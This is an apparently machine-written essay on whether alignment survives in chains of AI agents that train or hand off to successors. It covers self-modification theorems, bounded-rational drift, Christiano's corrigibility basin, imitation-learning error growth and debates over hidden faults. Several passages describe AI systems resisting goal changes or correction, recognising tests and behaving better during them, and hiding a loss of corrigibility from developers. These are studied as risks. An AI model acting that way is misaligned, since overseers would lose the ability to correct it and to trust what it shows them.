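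Whether such an agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that makes its utility function return 1, whatever happens on the board. A "hedonistic" agent judges future events by the utility function it will have by then, so it should enter the command and stop caring about chess. An "ignorant" agent overlooks the effect of self-modification on its later choices, so it is indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it with a useless one. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts what its modified self would do. It does not enter the command, because a modified self that is satisfied with any result would play worse chess.

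For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that every later policy makes choices as good as the original policy would have made, judged by the original utility function. They prove this by induction. If the agent at step t chooses optimally by that function, it won't hand over to a successor that would choose worse, because doing so would itself be a suboptimal choice. The successor is therefore optimal too. Each step preserves optimality in full, as in the proof about odd numbers, so the length of the chain doesn't matter.

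The original standard is the first agent's utility function, which may differ from what its designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly specified goal will preserve that goal and resist attempts to change it. The theorem therefore rules out drift from the first agent's goal, but only people can make sure that goal is right.

### Agents that choose almost perfectly

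No real agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) find that the theorem's guarantee can disappear completely when agents fall slightly short of this ideal.

Their agents discount the future. Utility that arrives k steps from now counts for γᵏ of its full value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, utility at the next step counts for 90% and utility one step later for 81%. The largest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this case. An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choices, including its choice of successors, give an expected total within ε of the best achievable.

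Suppose the first agent is an ε-optimizer when it starts. Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss at step t is at most

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss at step t is the utility that the agent misses from that step onwards, as valued at step t. Valued from the start, a loss of δ at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹δ. The first agent may lose at most ε in total, so γᵗ⁻¹δ can be at most ε, and δ at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. This bound grows with t because later losses are discounted more. The second term in the formula only caps the bound at the largest possible loss.

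With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.10 at step 23 and about 1.03 at step 45. At step 67 it reaches its maximum of 10, so the theorem no longer excludes even the worst possible agent. Better optimisation helps little, since reducing ε to 0.001 postpones the maximum by only 22 steps, to step 89. Making the agent more patient has a larger effect. With γ = 0.99 and ε still at 0.01, the bound does not reach its maximum, now 100, until step 918.

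Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing an agent that loses almost this much. At each step it can take a good action worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agents at steps 1 to 66 all take the good action and each passes control to the next, so anyone watching those steps would see perfect behaviour. From step 67 onwards, every agent takes the bad action. Discounted to the first step, the total loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, so the first agent still counts as a 0.01-optimizer.

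The bound rises smoothly, but the agent in this example gets worse all at once. The theorem allows a loss of ε once, at the start, rather than adding one at every hand-off, and discounting then makes a distant disaster count as a small loss. If every agent were an ε-optimizer by the original utility function when its own turn came, the loss would never exceed ε, by definition. The agent at step 66 falls far short of this condition, because its choice of successor loses 9 out of a possible 10. The theorem limits the error only at the first step, so Tětek and colleagues seem to go too far in suggesting that it can be read as showing that values may drift even if the error is bounded at every step.

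Whether the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers themselves care less about later steps, they lose at most ε by their own standards. But they may have introduced discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case they care about step 67 as much as step 1, while the agent does not, and their loss could exceed ε.

The bound also limits only the average loss over everything that might happen, not the loss in each case. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a warning light comes on at the first step, and the agent replaces itself with a useless successor if it does. With γ = 0.9, the loss is 9 if the light comes on but only 0.009 on average, so the agent is still a 0.01-optimizer.

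### Slightly wrong goals, faithfully kept

Tětek and colleagues reach a more reassuring result for agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong goal. They call an agent ε-misaligned if its utility function never differs from the correct one by more than ε. Such an agent loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ),

and this limit is the same at every step. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 it is 0.2, or 2% of the maximum. The factor of 2 arises because the agent can underrate the best action by ε and overrate a worse one by ε. For instance, if two actions are really worth 1 and 0.98 but the agent values both at 0.99, it may choose the worse one every time. It then loses 0.02 per step for as long as it runs, but the loss per step doesn't increase, because a perfect optimiser has no reason to give its successor a different goal.

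Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel here, because an error can lead the agent to an action worse than the best one but never to a better one. Suppose the agent's estimate of each action is randomly 0.01 too high or too low, except that no estimate can exceed 1. A quarter of the time, the two actions look equally good. If the agent then picks the worse one each time, it loses 0.005 per step on average, or 0.05 in total.

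The limit on the loss also stays fixed if the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly inaccurate beliefs about the world. However, the limit can be much larger (about 1.65 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9), because small prediction errors build up as the agent looks further ahead. After t steps, the agent's forecast can be wrong by as much as 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which has the same form as the chance that a chain contains a failure. These errors accumulate within a single forecast, and the agent's successors don't add to them.

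A developer should be careful about relying on the result for slightly wrong goals, because it requires the agent to optimise perfectly and its utility function to be almost right in every possible situation. The reward function in Armstrong's objection is not almost right in every situation. For agents with several imperfections at once, Tětek and colleagues add the separate limits together. Any error in optimisation therefore brings back the term that grows with t, and every real agent makes some.

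### What these theorems leave undecided

Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and say their results don't imply that every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification as such, and they leave out any human operator who could correct its goals or behaviour. An agent that could change itself only a little, or whose designers reviewed it every ten steps, might do far better. Tětek and colleagues suspect that other realistic models of imperfect agents would give similar results over long periods, but they have not proved this. They say the analysis would be significantly different for random errors that nearly average out to zero.

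It is also unclear how closely an agent that rewrites itself resembles a delegation chain. The agents in the theorem choose a successor's policy directly and know what it will do. A company or AI system that trains a new model can't choose its policy so precisely. Tětek and colleagues count influencing the development of a future AI as a kind of self-modification, which suggests that they expect their conclusions to carry over. But poor control over the result is a separate source of loss that their model doesn't include.

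Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent that changes itself can become unable to learn tasks from examples that it could learn before, even if each change increases its utility. This can happen if the range of models the agent might turn into keeps growing without limit. They therefore propose accepting a change only if it improves results on a validation test and keeps the agent within a fixed cap on complexity, which limits what the agent can become however many changes it makes.

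Limiting the pace of change gives a weaker guarantee. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes, as one option, letting a system's goals keep changing at a moderate pace. At a steady pace of ε per change, n changes can still move the goals by nε. The paper also discusses letting the system gradually revise the measure it uses to compare its present goals with its earlier ones. In that case the pace could grow while appearing constant, because the unit of measurement can change.

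Measurement could show which pattern of loss a real system follows. *SAHOO* (2026) introduces a "Goal Drift Index", which is designed to detect changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution as a system repeatedly improves itself. It reports better quality and stable alignment on three types of task, but leaves open whether the index would work against a system that tried to evade it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a system changes its own method of improvement, earlier verification may no longer apply. A developer who had measured a loss of 0.001 under the old method would then have to measure the loss again.

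### When the total stays below the margin

Small losses are harmless if they never use up the first agent's margin. If M is that margin, the condition is

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ ≤ M

for every length n that the chain could reach. In the running example M is 0.15. If the first agent had scored 0.10 instead of 0, M would be 0.05 and the chain could afford only two hand-offs at 0.02 each. Any hand-off that restored some alignment would count as a negative loss and make room for more.

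A developer can't observe later losses in advance, so she needs upper limits on them that add up to no more than M. She can't rely on an average from the first few hand-offs, because later losses can be larger, as in the chain whose misalignment grows by 10%. She can also meet the condition by stopping the chain early, and then she needs limits only for the hand-offs she allows.

For rare, serious failures, the chances of failure at each hand-off must add up to no more than the total risk the principal will accept. This works whether or not the failures are independent, but it is demanding. If the principal accepts a 1% risk over 1,000 hand-offs, each may have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. By the usual statistical standards, showing this would take about 300,000 representative tests with no failures. A developer who could run only 3,000 tests and saw no failures could support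 a limit of about 1 in 1,000 per hand-off, which would cover ten hand-offs at the same total risk.

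## How error correction could keep a chain aligned

A loss of alignment need not be permanent. If agents find and repair some of the errors they inherit, a chain can add new errors at every hand-off without ever using up its margin. Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that the right kind of agent would do this, even if its understanding of the principal's wishes was slightly wrong.

### Whose preferences the successor should share

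Suppose Alice wants short research summaries that never leave out a serious doubt about the results. Her assistant has learned that she likes short summaries, but it slightly underrates how much she cares about the doubts. It now has to train a successor.

Suppose first that the assistant wants a successor that shares its preferences. By its standards, underrating the doubts is not a mistake, and a successor that mentioned more of them would be worse. It therefore tries to pass on its preferences unchanged. Training is imperfect, so the successor inherits the old error and may pick up a new one. If the successor also wants a successor like itself, it passes both errors on to the third agent. The perfectly rational agents that Everitt and colleagues describe behave like this, since they preserve even a badly specified goal.

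Now suppose the assistant wants a successor that shares *Alice's* preferences. It doesn't know what it has got wrong, but it knows that its picture of her wishes is only approximate and that she would like it to improve. So it tells the successor to read her comments on earlier summaries and to ask her about unclear cases. The successor may find that she has complained twice that summaries left out doubts. Training still adds new errors, but some of the old ones disappear.

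The second assistant needs only a rough idea of what Alice wants. Christiano thinks an agent doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. If an agent is considering an action because it would manipulate Alice, the agent should easily predict that she would object. He expects such predictions to improve as agents become more capable. He sets aside whether a learned predictor stays reliable in unfamiliar situations, though he considers this a problem for any approach that uses machine learning.

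The argument also depends on why an agent accepts correction. Christiano has in mind an "act-based" agent, which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. She usually wants to be able to correct the agent, so it turns off because she wants it to. Another agent might accept correction only because it believes it shares its overseer's long-term values. In Christiano's view, even a slight difference in values would make that agent its overseer's adversary. A small error in the agent's values would then disable the mechanism that was supposed to correct it.

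### A balance beam and a ravine

Christiano contrasts two pictures of a series of AI systems in which each designs the next. In the first, the systems walk along a balance beam and could fall off at any moment, so developers would have to specify the right values exactly and preserve them exactly at each hand-off. In the second, the systems walk along the bottom of a ravine, where the sides lead them back after a small step in the wrong direction. Developers then need to start the systems close enough to the bottom and keep them from jumping out.

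The ravine is a basin of attraction, a region of possible agents from which successive hand-offs lead back toward a target. Christiano admits that this picture is simplified. Some changes that look small would still push an agent out of the basin, for example by damaging its willingness to accept correction. Developers therefore have to build agents whose *likely* successors all stay in the basin.

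Christiano uses the basin to defend an inductive argument about benign agents. Such an argument needs an invariant, a property that, if it holds before a hand-off, holds just as fully after it. He thinks it makes sense to treat being benign as an invariant, even though each agent could be slightly less benign than the last. He argues that as long as this drift is too small to disrupt corrigibility, the agents will keep trying to correct it. He adds that he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along, since it eventually leads to aligned behaviour and an inductive proof of it would be enough.

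The basin also lets him treat failures as "discrete events rather than worrying about slight perturbations". If the agents repair small errors, a developer can concentrate on whatever could push an agent out of the basin, such as a corrupted training run that produces a successor with no interest in Alice's complaints. The risk of such a failure grows with the number of hand-offs, so even with an excellent basin, a very long chain is safe only if each hand-off is very unlikely to push it out.

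Christiano calls his account "still not quite right and not at all formal".

### The ball in the bowl

Clymer reaches a similar view by asking whether his plan closes the gap between easy tests and hard tasks. Under the plan, agents make their tests harder as their work becomes harder. But some error might accumulate at every step and leave the last agents no safer than if the tasks had become harder all at once.

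He answers that errors need not accumulate if alignment is like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a nudge. Harder work disturbs the agents' alignment, but they restore it by finding and fixing whatever the change has broken. A big enough jump in difficulty would be like knocking the ball out of the bowl, so difficulty must increase gradually and leave time for repairs. He doesn't know whether real agents behave like this, though he thinks AI agents could investigate the question as well as human researchers could.

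Repairs also take effort. Redwood Research calls the effort needed to keep AI systems in the Basin of Good Deference, compared with the effort spent on making them more capable, the "deference-goodness tax". The tax could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as systems improve, or it could be ten times the effort spent on capability. A developer racing against a competitor may not be willing to put in that effort, and then the next alignment loss occurs before the last one has been corrected.

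### The condition for staying in the basin

Let e(n) be the misalignment score of agent n, measured from the original principal's wishes. The claim that agents correct errors then becomes

e(n+1) ≤ ρ·e(n) + δ.

Here ρ (rho) is the largest fraction of the inherited error that survives a hand-off, and δ (delta) is the largest new error a hand-off can add. If ρ = 1, the agents need not correct anything, and with δ = 0.02 the worst case is the running example. If ρ = 0.8, each hand-off removes at least a fifth of the inherited error.

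Applying the inequality n times gives

e(n) ≤ ρⁿ·e(0) + δ(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹).

When ρ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the first agent's own error eventually stops mattering. The sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − ρ). In the long run the error is therefore at most about

δ/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.02 this is 0.10. An agent at 0.10 loses a fifth of its error, which is 0.02, and gains 0.02 of new error, so the score stays the same. Above 0.10 the correction is larger than the new error, and below 0.10 it may be smaller.

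The inequality probably doesn't hold for every possible agent. One that is badly misaligned may have no wish to correct anything. Suppose it holds only in a basin of radius r, that is, for agents with scores up to r. A chain that starts in the basin never leaves it if

δ ≤ (1 − ρ)·r.

The proof is by induction. If e(n) ≤ r, then e(n+1) ≤ ρr + (1 − ρ)r = r, so agent n+1 is also in the basin and the inequality applies to it.

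For ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.15, the largest allowed δ is 0.03. The table shows the worst case for three chains that start at 0.

| Hand-offs | No correction, δ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.8, δ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.8, δ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.098 |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.074 | 0.148 |
| 7 | 0.140 | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| 8 | 0.160 | 0.083 | outside the basin |
| 21 | 0.420 | 0.099 | outside the basin |

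With δ = 0.02, the chain settles at 0.10 and stays clearly acceptable. With δ = 0.04, it leaves the basin at step 7. It would still settle at 0.20 if the agents kept correcting errors at the same rate. But if they stop correcting once outside the basin, each hand-off adds the full 0.04, and the chain becomes clearly unacceptable at step 14.

Weak correction helps little. If each agent removes only 5% of the error it inherits (ρ = 0.95) and each hand-off adds δ = 0.02, the error passes 0.15 at step 10, two hand-offs later than with no correction. With correction this weak, the error stays within 0.15 indefinitely only if each hand-off adds at most 0.0075.

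### What the inequality needs from the agents

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* describes what would bring an AI system closer to alignment each time someone updates its goals. First, the system must be willing to change its goals and remain willing after many changes. This is hard because a system that judges a proposed replacement by its present goals will always reject it. Second, the process of changing the goals must aim at what humans want, so the system has to care about this already. Without these two conditions, there is no reason to expect ρ to be below 1. Third, the updates must make progress overall without taking the system out of the basin. The condition on δ is an exact version of this third requirement for the simple case where alignment is a single score.

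Correction can also be too strong. *LSC-DPO* (2026) proves the same result about staying within a radius for a much narrower problem in direct preference optimization, a method for training a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. A feedback rule repeatedly adjusts one coefficient of the training process towards a target that moves as training continues. In that proof, ρ can be any number between 1 and a quantity that depends on η, the strength of the rule's reaction. For the target used in one set of experiments, this quantity is |1 − 0.4η|.

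The experiments broadly matched the theory. With η between 0.3 and 1, the training signal stayed close to its target after an initial adjustment. At η = 0.01, where the quantity is 0.996, the signal often fell below the target and recovered slowly. At η = 5, where the quantity is exactly 1, the signal fluctuated much more, and at η = 8 the rule failed to track the target reliably. An agent could overcorrect in a similar way. If Alice complains that a summary left out one doubt and the next summary includes forty trivial ones, the error has changed direction and may have grown.

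In that proof, δ is the largest distance the target can move in one step. The target in a delegation chain also moves if the principal changes her mind. A successor that matched her wishes perfectly last month may have some error today even though nothing went wrong in the hand-off, so δ has to cover this error as well.

Real disturbances may also have no fixed maximum. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) models an agent whose behaviour drifts at a rate α while a recovery process pulls it back at a rate γ, with random noise of size σ. Average drift settles at α/γ, which corresponds to δ/(1 − ρ), and its variance settles at σ²/(2γ). Recovery keeps the spread finite, whereas it keeps growing in the random walk described earlier. With α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.02, the average is again 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.03, so drift is above 0.15 roughly 6% of the time. If recovery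 fails above that level, the agent will eventually cross it and not come back, so a low average drift doesn't guarantee that the agent stays aligned.

*AOI* (2025), which describes a system of cooperating language-model agents, assumes an inequality of this form and deduces that the system's state stays within bounds. The deduction is sound, but the mathematics can't show that a real system corrects its errors, so anyone relying on the result has to measure how much error the agents remove.

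### Why this escapes the sorites

The inductive argument now has a different second premise:

(1) The first agent is in the basin.

(2) If an agent is in the basin, its successor is in the basin too.

(3) So every agent in the chain is in the basin.

Unlike the old premise, this one is not a tolerance principle. Suppose an agent scores 0.15, at the edge of the basin. The old premise allows a successor at 0.17. Under the new one, with ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.02, the successor can score at most 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.14, so it has to be better than the agent that produced it.

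Agents can get worse from one hand-off to the next while staying well inside the basin. In the chain that settles at 0.10, every agent is slightly worse than its predecessor. But "in the basin" means "scores at most 0.15" for every agent, so the property passes down the chain without weakening. The no-loss premise also avoids the sorites, but it is harder to satisfy because it allows no successor to be worse than its predecessor.

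The premise also doesn't depend on where "acceptable" stops applying. A radius of 0.15 ends where the clearly acceptable region ends, which may make a developer uneasy because "clearly acceptable" is vague too, but she can choose a smaller radius. With ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.02, any radius of at least 0.10 meets the condition, provided the inequality holds throughout it. If she picks 0.12, every agent in the chain stays at least 0.03 away from the doubtful region and is acceptable under all the theories of vagueness.

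She can't choose the range of scores over which the agents correct errors, however. Suppose they reliably remove a fifth of the inherited error only while their scores are below 0.08. A chain with δ = 0.02 can reach 0.083 at step 8, and after that it isn't guaranteed to settle at 0.10. The premise can therefore be false, but whether it is depends on how the agents behave, which experiments can test. The tolerance principle, by contrast, fails for any chain that runs in small steps from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable agents, whatever the agents are like. Whether real agents keep correcting errors is a separate question, as is which other invariants might work better.

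### Correction by the original expert in imitation learning

Imitation learning is a well-known case in machine learning where correction provably changes how errors grow. A program learns a task by copying an expert, such as steering a car in a racing game from recordings of a good player. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation.

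The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into. If the expert never goes near the edge of the track, the recordings contain no examples of steering back. One small mistake can take the program to the edge, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound, and gave a bound on how much worse the program can do than the expert. This bound grows with the square of the task's length.

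Suppose the program disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's own situations, the task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The program's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε.

Roughly, the first mistake could happen at any of T steps, with probability about ε at each, and it could spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems show this quadratic growth. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training, it always sees the correct previous item, but afterwards it relies on its own last prediction. With an error rate of 0.1%, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect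 on later predictions. Doubling the length to 200 steps gives about 17.7 mistakes, nearly four times as many.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It trains a program on the expert's recordings, as in behaviour cloning, then lets the program do the task and records the situations it gets into, mistakes included. The expert says what he would have done in each situation. DAgger adds these answers to the data and trains a new program on everything collected so far, so that the program learns how to steer back after a mistake. It repeats this process and keeps the program that does best on a validation test.

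If a program disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that *it* gets into, its extra cost is at most

uTε,

where u is the most that one departure from the expert's choice can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, Ross and colleagues start with the expert in control for the whole task and give the program one more step at a time. Each extra step matters only if the program chooses differently from the expert, and it then costs at most u. Adding up the T replacements gives uTε. With T = 100, ε = 0.1% and u = 2, for example, this is 0.2, while the quadratic bound allows 10.

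The first bound corresponds to a chain without correction, and the second to one that stays in a basin. Both limit the total cost, so dividing them by T gives a limit on the average cost per step. For behaviour cloning, that limit is Tε, which rises as the task gets longer, much as the score rises in the running example. For a program that meets the second bound, the limit is uε, however long the task is.

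DAgger's result depends on several conditions. The expert must be available to judge the situations that the program gets into. The number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and possibly as fast as its square if each round provides only limited data. The measure of error used in training must be bounded and strongly convex. Because ε is now the error of the best single program in hindsight, some program of the available kind must also be able to imitate the expert well. The bound also includes a constant that doesn't depend on T. Most importantly, mistakes must be recoverable. u stays small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one wrong move can ruin the rest of the task, which makes the bound quadratic again.

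Later work has narrowed the gap between the two methods. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that behaviour cloning can keep error growth linear without further questions to the expert, provided it uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. The result applies when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the program uses one set of learned parameters for the whole task, and some available program could match the expert exactly. Under those conditions alone, interactive methods such as DAgger can't do better in general.

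If each step has its own separately learned policy, however, the bound for behaviour cloning remains quadratic, and Foster and colleagues note that querying the expert can still help. A chain in which each agent trains the next seems closer to this case than to one program that performs a whole task, although a hand-off is not the same as a step. Foster and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of interactive learning seen in practice are probably real, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

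In a delegation chain, the original principal would play the role of DAgger's expert. She would have to look at the situations that late agents actually create and say what she would have wanted there. If the agent just before each late agent answered instead, the late agent would learn to imitate it, including any errors it had inherited.

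## Whether the ability to correct errors survives along the chain

Agents that correct errors at every hand-off can still drift, because they may correct toward the wrong party's wishes. Alice's second assistant wanted a successor that shared Alice's own preferences, but a subagent three levels down may never hear from Alice. When it is unsure, it asks the agent that gave it the task, and that agent has errors of its own.

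### Correction toward the wrong target

Suppose every successor starts with its delegator's misalignment score plus a new error of 0.025. It then removes a fifth of the difference between itself and whoever corrects it. If the original principal corrects it, that difference is its entire error, so

e(n+1) = 0.8 × (e(n) + 0.025) = 0.8·e(n) + 0.02,

and the chain settles at 0.10. If the immediate delegator corrects it, the difference is only the new 0.025. The successor keeps everything it inherited, so

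e(n+1) = e(n) + 0.8 × 0.025 = e(n) + 0.02.

This is the running example again, with a clearly unacceptable agent at step 21. The agents in the two chains are equally willing to accept correction and equally good at acting on it. The table adds two chains in which successors remove 90% of the difference instead of 20%.

| Hand-offs | A fifth, toward delegator | A fifth, toward principal | 90%, toward delegator | 90%, toward principal |
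|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.140 | 0.079 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| 21 | 0.420 | 0.099 | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| 161 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.403 | 0.003 |

With strong correction toward the delegator, the chain lasts much longer but still becomes clearly unacceptable at step 161. Even weak correction toward the principal keeps the error within a fixed limit.

The principal needn't correct every agent. Suppose every fifth agent consults her and reduces its difference from her by 90%, while each of the others reduces its difference from its delegator by 20%. The score then never rises above 0.092. If only every tenth agent consults her, the score passes 0.15 at step 8, before the first consultation.

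Christiano's corrigible agent would presumably avoid the mistake, because it would treat its delegator's instructions as evidence of what the overseer wants. It can do this only if it knows who the overseer is and can learn about her from someone other than its delegator. In the conference example, the agent looking for cheap fares had never heard of the elderly speakers.

The principal's own wishes can also change. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but has no time to look through them all, so the valet could alter the will by choosing which photos go on top. A corrigible valet would pick a representative selection. But suppose the billionaire knows he is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, though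 his idea of what he was like then is badly distorted. The valet then has to choose whether to follow the wishes of the billionaire as he is now, as he was, or as he thinks he was.

In the discussion under the post, Christiano answered "Definitely current user", because he saw no other way to get a basin of attraction. Another commenter objected that the basin then moves and the AI can push it. If an AI persuades its user of something false, she will correct the AI toward her new belief, and nothing pulls either of them back. Christiano agreed that this can happen, but he wants the AI to influence her values only in ways she wants, so that she is no worse off than if she had reflected without it. The commenter replied that small errors about which influence she wants could compound.

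Christiano did not think this problem was unique to AI. He found it plausible that AI will cause less unendorsed change in people's values than developments such as compulsory schooling and weaker family ties already have. That may be a reason not to single out AI, but it doesn't make a long chain any more likely to serve the principal's original wishes.

### Errors that nobody detects

Agents can deliberately correct only errors that someone notices. Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but must assure a customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests quickly reveal leaks, drag and poor handling under load, and the builder fixes them. But they can't reproduce the stresses of an ocean storm or show what salt, sea life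 and careless crews will do to the hull. The builder can still succeed by estimating the worst waves, working out how strong each part must be and testing the parts separately. A builder who fixed only the problems found on the lake would have a ship that passed every test but could sink in its first storm.

Developers test AI systems while the systems have little power and haven't thought about how to improve themselves. For Gillen, the storm is the same system after ten large research projects, during which it has redesigned parts of itself. He expects developers to fix the visible problems and then run out of "fuel", meaning failures they can see and learn from. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which may remove the cause or only teach the system to pass the test. As one example of a hidden fault, he describes a person who behaves well to please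 an imaginary mentor and may stop once he believes he knows more than the mentor does.

Undetected errors can undo the benefit of correcting the rest. Suppose each hand-off adds 0.015 of visible error and 0.005 of hidden error, and each agent removes a fifth of the visible error it inherits but none of the hidden error. Visible error levels off at 0.075, but hidden error keeps growing, and the total passes 0.15 at step 16 and 0.40 at step 66. A developer who plotted only the visible error would see it level off and might conclude that the agents were safely in the basin.

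One commenter replied that a shipbuilder can leave the lake gradually. The crew could take the ship out to sea for half an hour on a calm day, return to study the sensor readings, and go a little further next time. The commenter thought safety engineers in every field have to work like this, and worried mainly that AI developers would rush. Gillen considers a similar plan, in which developers keep testing and retraining an AI while it does research and slowly enters the new conditions. He doubts this would help much. By then the AI would be a better researcher than any human and, unlike a ship, could recognise a test and behave better during it. If it discovered that it would rather not be corrigible, developers might see no sign of it.

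Another reader asked about a middle ground, where the AI has begun to run into a problem and reports it. Gillen agreed that this was possible, but thought many such changes were too sudden. Gillen's example was that people who notice they don't endorse a habit usually stop endorsing it immediately. Someone replied that they may still take years to break the habit, and that people who lose their faith often do so in stages. Gillen thought religion was a decent comparison, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch the doubts early. The speed of the change matters because a gradual change gives someone time to correct it, while a sudden one can take an agent out of the basin in a single hand-off. Both sides reasoned from human psychology, which may be a poor guide to AI systems.

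Developers could also look inside the model for faults that don't show in its behaviour. Gillen agrees that every problem they find this way improves the odds, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly with present methods. For instance, a model's written reasoning won't reveal a habit that the model hasn't examined yet. He would be more optimistic if developers could read a model's beliefs and desires and verify that they were the real ones.

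Gillen calls the iterative approach "near guaranteed to fail". He reaches this estimate by imagining faults that could pass every test and judging roughly how plausible each is. He admits this method could exaggerate the risk, because it encourages inventing far-fetched faults, or understate it, because nobody can imagine every possible fault.

### Stability in every direction

A single misalignment score also leaves out the many ways an agent can change. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, considers a corrigible algorithm with a million parameters. If it is in a basin, it must return when something pushes it along any of the million dimensions. Each extra condition makes the claim less likely. If each return had an independent 99.999% chance, the chance that all million would hold would be about 0.005%.

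One commenter replied that the same reasoning would show that valleys don't exist. The bottom of a valley has to be lowest in infinitely many compass directions, but those directions aren't independent, because the same geological processes shaped the terrain in all of them. The commenter also thought that learning and self-modification would probably move an agent in relatively few directions, because most possible changes to it would be bad.

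Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, objected that Byrnes's reasoning would equally show that AI systems can't be dangerous, because danger too would have to survive a million kinds of change. He thinks one argument can cover all the cases, because an intelligent agent that wants to stay corrigible won't choose a change that would make it less so. He compared this to the glasses in his house, which aren't all broken even though most ways of handling a glass would break it.

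Byrnes thinks the million conditions call for an argument of this kind, and doubts that anyone has supplied one. Gandhi can refuse the murder pill because he knows what it does. But a book or a new idea can also change someone's values, and readers find this out only afterwards, if at all. Byrnes imagines an AI, devoted to its supervisor, that learns from psychology books how much she loves her best friend. It comes to care about the friend too, decides to protect the friend even from the supervisor, and then resists any order to remove this exception to its loyalty. Shah considers this a general problem of goal drift, which should become less serious as agents become more intelligent. Byrnes replies that an AI might become dangerous before it is intelligent enough to keep its goals stable.

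Error in a single unstable direction can ruin a long chain. Suppose the first agent has an error of 0.10, of which 0.09 shrinks by a fifth at every hand-off and 0.01 grows by 2%. If the hand-offs add no new error, the total falls below 0.02 by step 20, which would look encouraging, but then rises and passes 0.15 at step 137. This growth would not happen if neither the first agent nor any hand-off introduced an error in the unstable direction. The reply about few dimensions therefore works if the hand-offs avoid the unstable directions, but using few directions is not enough by itself.

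Another participant compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. As long as the probe listens for messages and reprograms itself when it receives a valid one, the engineers can change almost anything about it, including the programming language it accepts. If they switch it to an awkward language, they can still change it back. But if they accidentally send software that doesn't work, the probe stops responding to signals. The probe moves back toward the middle of the basin because the engineers want it to. Byrnes agreed that most defects could be corrected this way, but thought an uncorrectable one would probably appear if the system ran long enough.

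Hobson (2022), in *On corrigibility and its basin*, similarly defines the basin as every algorithm corrigible enough that human programmers could make it fully corrigible by actively working on it. An AI that shuts down whenever it sees a picture of a banana is well inside the basin, because its programmers can ask it about glitches and tell it to remove this one. The basin's size also depends on who is correcting the AI. Hobson says that an empty Python terminal is outside the basin for him, if he has a week to think, but might be inside it for someone extremely good at programming AI. In a delegation chain, the agents may become harder for the original principal to understand, so the basin could shrink even if the agents remained just as willing to accept correction.

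### Corrigibility as the only goal

Byrnes also describes an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception will almost certainly never matter, so the AI may seem more than 99.9% corrigible. But it would work against any attempt to remove the exception, and Byrnes wonders whether to call it 0% corrigible instead.

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposes to avoid such exceptions through "Corrigibility As Singular Target" (CAST), which makes corrigibility an AI's only goal. A corrigible AI wants to help its principal find and fix the AI's flaws. Adding another goal, such as curing cancer or respecting copyright for its own sake, gives the AI a reason it would otherwise lack to resist anyone who might change that goal.

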